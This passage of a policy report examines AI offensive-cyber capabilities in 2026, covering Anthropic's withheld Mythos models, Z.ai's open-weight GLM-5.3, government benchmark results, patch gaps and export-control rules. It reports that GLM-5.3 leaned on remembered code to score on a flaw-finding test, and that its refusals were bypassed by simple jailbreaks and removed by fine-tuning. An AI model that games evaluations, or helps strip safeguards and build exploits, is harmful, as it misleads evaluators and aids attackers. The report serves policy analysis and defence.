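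In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar then ran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. The models found the flaw from Anthropic's showcase but also raised many false alarms. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a separate attempt in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the FreeBSD and OpenBSD examples and one in the encryption library Botan. The company still calls its overall result mixed. As The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes, neither AISLE nor Vidoc disputes how well Mythos performs overall.

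Together, these experiments show that much of the ability to find flaws was already publicly available in April to anyone willing to sort through the results, including a patient attacker. The experiments are much weaker evidence that cheap models could turn those flaws into working attacks.

### OpenAI's parallel programme

OpenAI caught up quickly on some tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and slightly better on isolated expert tasks. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

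By early May, less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, the public could use GPT-5.5. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version and offered models with fewer guardrails to vetted defenders through its Trusted Access programme. It had already placed similar restrictions on GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for security work.

Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, including its uses in science and ordinary programming, while OpenAI withheld only certain kinds of help. OpenAI's approach gave the public the other benefits, but it depends on its guardrails working. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos.

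Sceptics pointed out that no wave of attacks followed the release of GPT-5.5. That could mean the fears were exaggerated, but it could also mean that the guardrails worked or that GPT-5.5 was less dangerous than the early comparisons suggested.

### What Mythos added

Epoch AI's June review supports the last of these explanations. Many early comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them, and some used the weaker internal version of Mythos. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, the version that members received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

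If other leading models had followed the trend, they would have matched Mythos at writing exploits around November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Under either estimate, defenders had little time to fix thousands of flaws. The open-weight GLM-5.3 reached a comparable level later in the year.

It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity.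 Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

This makes the case for withholding Mythos somewhat stronger. Attackers need working exploits, while defenders can often fix a flaw without one, as Mozilla does. Excluded defenders could still search for flaws with public models, so they lost less than attackers did. They did lose help with checking findings, where defenders are short of people, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also prove that the flaw is real. Even with Mythos, early users needed experienced researchers to validate the results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

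Some critics saw the restriction as marketing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), published in June, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Schneier also found the low number of patches suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws. It does not support extending the criticism to exploits, where AISI and outside benchmarks also found a large improvement. Anthropic said there were few patches because maintainers were overloaded and had not had the reports for long. The second reason was much weaker by November, when 88% of the reported flaws still had no known patch.

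### Giving defenders the results instead of the model

Anthropic widened access after the spring but did not release an unrestricted model to everyone. It introduced a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June, but a US government order soon interrupted access to it. The public got a version called Claude Fable 5, which blocks security work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

In August the company began offering Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Because they cannot talk to the model, they cannot ask it for an exploit. This lets many more defenders benefit, but a list of flaws also helps attackers, who could download open-source code and submit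 it. The arrangement therefore still depends on knowing who the customers are and whose code they submit.

Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. Much of this was for patching, where the earlier effort had stalled. On 6 October it replaced the single group of insiders with three levels of access for security professionals who pass a check. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels, and all three include Claude Mythos 5.1.

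## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model reaches the withheld level

In late August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for part of the Chrome browser almost as often as Mythos Preview did. Anyone with enough hardware could now run a model with much of the ability that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders.

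### Measuring the open-weight lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tests. The estimate is based on 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security experience, and eight normally take an expert with ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI then matched each open-weight model to a closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between their release dates.

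GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, came out in June and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The upper figure of seven months comes from The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not led the field on cyber tasks even when new. AISI treats these long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step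 or cannot keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 70 long runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

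AISI's method measures how old a closed model is when an open one catches up with it. It does not predict how long the next catch-up will take, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the four-to-seven-month lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November.

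### Kimi K3 falls short

The next candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as a hosted model on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

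The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn partial credit for 16 achievements. The most serious is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

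Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 earned all its credit for the earlier stages of an exploit and did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable US models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, achieved full code execution on an average of 20 tasks.

On The Last Ones, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If the true success rate were one in ten, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and on a real network failed attempts might expose the attacker.

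*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model could do this at the end of 2025. But Kimi K3 had no confirmed success on Irregular's hardest set of tasks, which requires research on real targets. Irregular thinks unreliability over long tasks limited the model more than gaps in its security knowledge did.

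### Z.ai waits two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks for safety reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners would get access to the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service. According to CNA, Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users.

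Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai did not train a new model from scratch. It let the model practise finding flaws, and the model's cyber abilities grew faster than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had not intended such a large improvement in building exploits. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than two months after GLM-5.2. A regulator who watched only for large new training runs might have missed the change.

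Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced models instead of depending on a few closed providers. On X, it wrote that the world needed "an open shield". A programme called Open Source Shield would audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model. Maintainers could also ask the company to scan their code.

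Z.ai supported this argument with its own search for flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. The oldest dated from 1981, according to baeke.info (2026), a news digest. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the flaws by then and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Two weeks later, anyone who downloaded the model could start looking for the same flaws, probably before most of them had a patch.

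Two weeks may be enough to test a model's safeguards, but it is very short for repairing software. At the rates used earlier, with the adversary's search and the defender's deployment each taking about five months, Commey's formula gives a two-week window only a 9% chance of producing protection in time. The safeguards work also mattered mainly for Z.ai's hosted service. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights.

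IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai published the weights after about two weeks, as promised, which puts the release at around 28 August. The licence requires some large companies that host the model for others to pass a security review by Z.ai. This gives Z.ai some influence over established businesses, but a criminal with a copy of the weights can ignore the licence. The model's Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Far fewer people probably run the model, since one user can download it many times and many who download it lack the hardware.

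### What the tests found

Z.ai's own results suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best US models at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits, with partial credit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
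| ExploitGym, exploits completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, exploits completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's model on CyberGym by about ten of 1,507 tasks in a single run, so the result is best treated as a tie. Sources also differ on which Anthropic model was used in the comparison. CNA and DeepLearning.AI call it Mythos 5, but Z.ai's model card lists it as Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards.

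CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of tests (reported in Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The frontier in this comparison included models available only to vetted users.

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which states that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), a difference that chance alone could easily produce. On another of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while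 neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 did so on any task.

Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, and Anthropic scored it at 12%. Z.ai gave partial credit and combined what the model achieved across three attempts at each flaw, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

Anthropic also had researchers use the model on real software. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

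The comparisons are reasonably consistent. Z.ai found GLM-5.3 behind the newest US models at building exploits, while Anthropic found it about equal to a model from April. CAISI's four-month lag, counted back from August, also gives April. However, Epoch AI's October estimate of the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities was longer, at six to seven months, so the figure depends on which tests an evaluator chooses and how it combines them.

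Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, which is a reason to treat its report with caution. The company also used the report to argue for independent government testing of sufficiently capable models. CAISI's similar assessment of GLM-5.3's abilities makes that part of the report more credible, although CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor in AI.

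Irregular's independent tests also support Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the model refused openly malicious requests, but simple methods often bypassed its refusals. The same methods did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone with the weights can also remove GLM-5.3's refusals with little loss of ability, and several developers published altered versions within days.

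### How long the window lasted

The announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April came 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and about 143 days before it published the weights. That is near the lower end of AISI's range. It is also earlier than Anthropic suggested in June, when it forecast that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, though Z.ai is only one company.

Defenders who joined the programme late had much less time. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had about 87 days before GLM-5.3 became available for download. In Mosk's data, large firms typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw. At that speed, a flaw that a new member found on its first day would still have been unpatched when the weights came out.

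The end of August is an approximate end date, because attackers find substitutes at different times. Some may have had one earlier. In June the Chinese security company 360 announced a system for finding flaws that combined AI models with security data and automated tools, and said it was equivalent to Mythos. CNA notes that nobody had independently verified the claim. Other attackers would have needed weeks after the release to get suitable hardware and learn to use the model.

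### Equal scores and unequal use

ExploitBench tests one stage of an attack on one component of one browser. To break into a particular company, an attacker also needs a flaw in something the company uses, a way to deliver the exploit, and a way to move through the network unnoticed. Lambert similarly points out that a browser exploit does nothing until somebody plants it on a website and a victim visits the site.

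GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

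Memory may also inflate some benchmark scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what somebody changed, but memory doesn't help in the same way with a flaw that was there from the start, because there is no correct version to remember. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so memory does not necessarily distort comparisons between open and closed models, but it makes high scores less informative about attacks on unfamiliar software.

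Hardware is another obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Compressed versions need less, but IlSoftware.it notes that they still require substantial equipment. Lawfare urged governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer, but GLM-5.3 was less capable than Mythos 5 and too large for a desktop computer. An organised criminal group could still rent the hardware, so the hardware requirement mainly keeps out people with little money or skill.

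In other respects, benchmark scores may understate how useful an open-weight model is to attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime. An AI agent that helps at many stages, from breaking in to spreading through the victim's network, could therefore matter more than one that excels only at writing exploits. Two months before GLM-5.3, Saxe thought GLM-5.2 was already good enough for this. On this view, attackers' ability to use a competent agent in private matters more than how close open-weight models are to matching Mythos on exploits.

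### Cheap exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench more closely resembles an attacker building an exploit from a patch that users haven't installed yet. Mythos Preview had already built exploits from Firefox patches in tests by Xiao and colleagues, but Anthropic could decide who used that model.

Anthropic tried a comparable task with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open-weight version. A researcher gave the model public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined the two into an exploit for a computer with a different type of processor. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

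Epoch AI then examined what open-weight models mean for the patch gap. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and combine them into a possible attack. They created a website that let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. Epoch AI has no closed model to sell, so its result is useful support for Anthropic's similar browser experiment.

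The people in both experiments knew what they were looking for, and neither experiment shows how often the model would fail for someone with less experience. But they show that withholding Mythos Preview no longer prevented a capable outsider from attempting this kind of work. A vendor's best protection was now to shorten the patch gap.

### The disclosures of October

In the second half of October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert mentions PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a widely used system for storing and developing code. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that cyber incident responders were under strain.

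A disclosure usually means that someone on the defenders' side found the flaw, and often that a patch is ready. A rise in disclosures can therefore mean that defenders are removing flaws faster, and Lambert interprets the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. But after each disclosure, organisations have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. When hundreds of disclosures arrive together, an organisation with a small staff has to delay some of the patches.

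Attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws. In Garrity's count of flaws found with AI tools, the share was 1.3%. If that share stayed the same while the total number of disclosed flaws more than doubled, as VulnCheck's count did in 2026, attackers would use more than twice as many. But Garrity's count predates GLM-5.3, and cheaper exploits could raise the share.

The timing of the October disclosures does not show that open-weight models caused them. They came about eight weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which would have given researchers time to use it. But many researchers allowed vendors 90 days to prepare a patch, so some flaws made public in late October may have been reported in July, before GLM-5.3 existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been giving more defenders access to their best models. Some later disclosures may come from Z.ai's own stock of secret flaws, which the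 company says its model found before its release.

Attributing attacks is harder still. Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack predated the release of GLM-5.3's weights. An agent is also separate from the model it runs on, so finding an open-source agent does not prove that the attackers used an open-weight model.

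At the end of October, hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI later blamed North Korea, and Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, partly by holding fake job interviews. They also took over one of the exchange's own AI tools. None of this shows that an open-weight model made the theft possible, and Lambert considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator of new dangers because it has suffered large thefts for years.

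Misuse of open-weight models may be more common than the public record shows. If criminals use a hosted model, its provider can find the activity in its logs and publish a report, as Anthropic has done about attackers who used Claude. No company has such logs for a model that criminals run on their own machines. Investigators must rely on traces left on the victim's systems, which may not reveal which model wrote the code, or whether a model wrote it. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of AI-assisted attacks that involve hosted models.

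### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold as Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to increase the number of security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly changing the level of risk.

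Lambert was responding to strong warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert regards the more extreme warnings as testable predictions, and he thought they were on course to be proved wrong.

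DeepLearning.AI's article also suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 failed to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Anthropic's results weaken that argument because GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released about a month later, produced complete exploits on the same benchmark.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He admitted that he was not a cybersecurity expert and that he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now expected that companies would have to change how they work with software, at considerable expense and after a period of turbulence. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He thought the disruption had so far affected companies that run large digital products but not public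 infrastructure, though he accepted that this could change.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been released in April. By late August, selected defenders had already had almost five months to fix their most important software, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Defenders' public tools had also improved through several more months of ordinary AI progress. In April, attackers with the weights would have faced browsers and operating systems that still had all those flaws, and defenders who had not yet learned to process thousands of reports. The early access may be one reason the release of GLM-5.3 caused so little visible harm.

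A month or two is also a short time in which to look for harm. Attackers often start using a flaw months after it becomes public, and spies try to go unnoticed. The absence of a visible disaster by October is good evidence against the prediction that an open-weight model at this level would bring down essential services within weeks, but much weaker evidence against slower increases in theft and espionage.

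However, the slow pace of patching supports Lambert's view. In early November, about 4,500 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. If the months of early access were all that prevented disaster, then with so many flaws unpatched, attackers with GLM-5.3 should have had plenty of opportunities. Perhaps most of the flaws are of little use to an attacker, as the maintainers' lower severity ratings suggest. Or criminals may already have more ways into poorly protected networks than they can use, in which case a better supply of exploits would add less harm than people warned.

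## Rules for publishing model weights

Z.ai chose to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. A government could require a longer wait, but the rule would work only before publication and only on developers the government can reach. The United States mostly leaves published weights alone and restricts chips instead. The European Union imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models, and in October 2026 China proposed requiring licences to export weights.

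### Where a rule stops working

A developer who publishes weights, or lets them leak, cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. A court could order a website to remove the file, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

Replacing a dangerous version with a safer one does not work well either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicts that open models will have the same problems with updates as open-source software, and notes that users have different incentives to install updates. A company installs a security patch to protect itself, but someone who misuses a model has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests.

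Built-in safeguards do not last after a model's weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two ways around them. Users can jailbreak the model by wording a request so that the model complies despite its training to refuse, or they can fine-tune it, which changes the weights. A law that requires safeguards at release therefore covers the developer's version, but not the versions other people make from it.

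A national rule also has little force abroad. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models. The next day Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, which the American order could not have prevented. Lawfare describes the release as the market's reply, but one day was too short for Z.ai to have planned it in response.

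Even if a rule kept one model from being published, attackers might get the capability from another. Anthropic's $20 exploit for known flaws came from GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model than the one that caused most of the concern. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* similarly argues that hosted models can give much of the same written help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as open ones, and that the harder obstacles are practical skill, materials and laboratory access. But the comparison is incomplete, because only hosted models come with monitoring.

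### What a restriction can still do

A restriction can keep a capability from people who use whatever is easiest to get. Refusals alone do little to stop them, since people published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days and a beginner can download one as easily as the original. Leaving the dangerous skill out of the model works better. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

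Restoring the missing skill requires further training, which takes suitable data, chips and expertise. That excludes most low-skilled attackers, but it would not stop a strong team, since Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its cyber skills through post-training alone.

A developer can also hold back only its strongest model. Alibaba released the full version of its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. These companies acted after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, which suggests that a draft rule can change what developers do. They had other reasons too. Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models were approaching the point where their cyber abilities could do real harm, and the security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

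A delay also leaves time for testing. The standards profile advises developers to offer a model as a hosted service first, and to publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. During that time, the provider can see in its logs how people try to misuse the model. It cannot learn from the logs what people could do after altering the weights, so testers have to fine-tune the model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests whenever the release mode changes, and going from a hosted service to published weights is such a change.

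### American and European law

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to some foreign data centres, but not to publish them. Just Security attributes this exemption partly to the backlash against a Californian AI safety bill, and argues that people would get around controls on open models anyway. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before enforcing it.

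According to the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies China, the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. Vagle argues that a licensing system for weights might also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. The list names foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply, so a listing would limit what a developer can buy but would not stop it from publishing weights.

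Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. The European Union takes roughly this approach. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, excuses developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

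These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before publishing a model. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which would stop the company from distributing it but would not delete copies that others already have.

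### Slowing the next model

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosted access is one possible chokepoint, because the provider can refuse a customer. But this kind of control can be crude. In response to the order of 12 June, Anthropic shut the two models down for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

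Controls on chips affect models that developers have not trained yet. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Lambert estimated that serving a model the size of Mythos takes on the order of 100 chips. A Chinese company could probably still rent that many, so the rule mainly limits training.

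Early reports suggest that the US rule restricting overseas computing could lengthen the open-weight lag. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new restrictions could push the release into 2027, according to a source cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The model was already behind schedule within a week of the rule taking effect, so the rule probably did not cause the whole delay.

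Slowing the followers could help defenders considerably. In the earlier example using Commey's formula, attackers needed five months on average to find a substitute, and a six-month defender-first window gave defenders a 47% chance of finishing their protection in time. If attackers needed ten months, the chance would rise to 57%. With a 12-month window, it would rise from 51% to 66%. In this example, doubling the time attackers need helps more than doubling the window. But doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would not necessarily double that time, because attackers can also turn to models from other developers.

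Chip controls are less suited to preventing a jump like GLM-5.3's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on rented computing mostly affect pretraining, the expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Measures against distillation work faster because they interfere with post-training, which produces releases like GLM-5.3 that come between flagship models. Whether distillation contributed to GLM-5.3 is unknown, though Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot.

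Zhou reports that Anthropic has since made distillation harder by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, which people had done to extract the model's reasoning. The importance of distillation is disputed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, while Moonshot attributes the model's improvement to architectural changes.

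The controls may also weaken as Chinese chips improve. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

### China's proposed export licences

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, the draft would ban some exports, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Other technologies would need an export licence, including the weights of any model that meets at least one of three criteria.

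| Criterion in the draft | Chinese models as of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None, and the largest used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| In the global top ten for certain capabilities | Depends on the ranking |

The figures in the right-hand column come from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far below the limit of 2 trillion, and no Chinese model reaches the computing limit. The draft would therefore cover a similar model only if it ranked in the top ten or met one of the separate criteria for finding software flaws or writing malicious code. ChinaTalk also notes that developers choose a model's size, so they could stay just under the parameter limit.

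Developers could probably still publish most models. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source releases that need a licence may get one automatically. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a ministry spokesperson implied companies could export as soon as they had reported a release. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. If licences for models took as long, the wait would be about the two weeks Z.ai chose. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish before the rule is final.

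The draft is also vague. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes models run more efficiently, and Colville could not tell whether the new rule would require a licence for it. For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

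Beijing has reasons both to restrict open weights and to support them. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a ministry spokesperson cites the risk that non-state actors will use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. ChinaTalk thinks that several of the controls, including those on frontier models, mainly protect intellectual property. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open weights help China compensate for its shortage of computing power and let its government and military run models offline on classified data. Colville concludes that the ministries want to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but could later use the same licences to delay or block them.

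The Chinese draft covers installing a restricted model on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through its developer's service. American policy in June instead restricted hosted models and left published weights alone. The Chinese draft targets the more important step for preventing misuse, because weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

### Countries that depend on other people's weights

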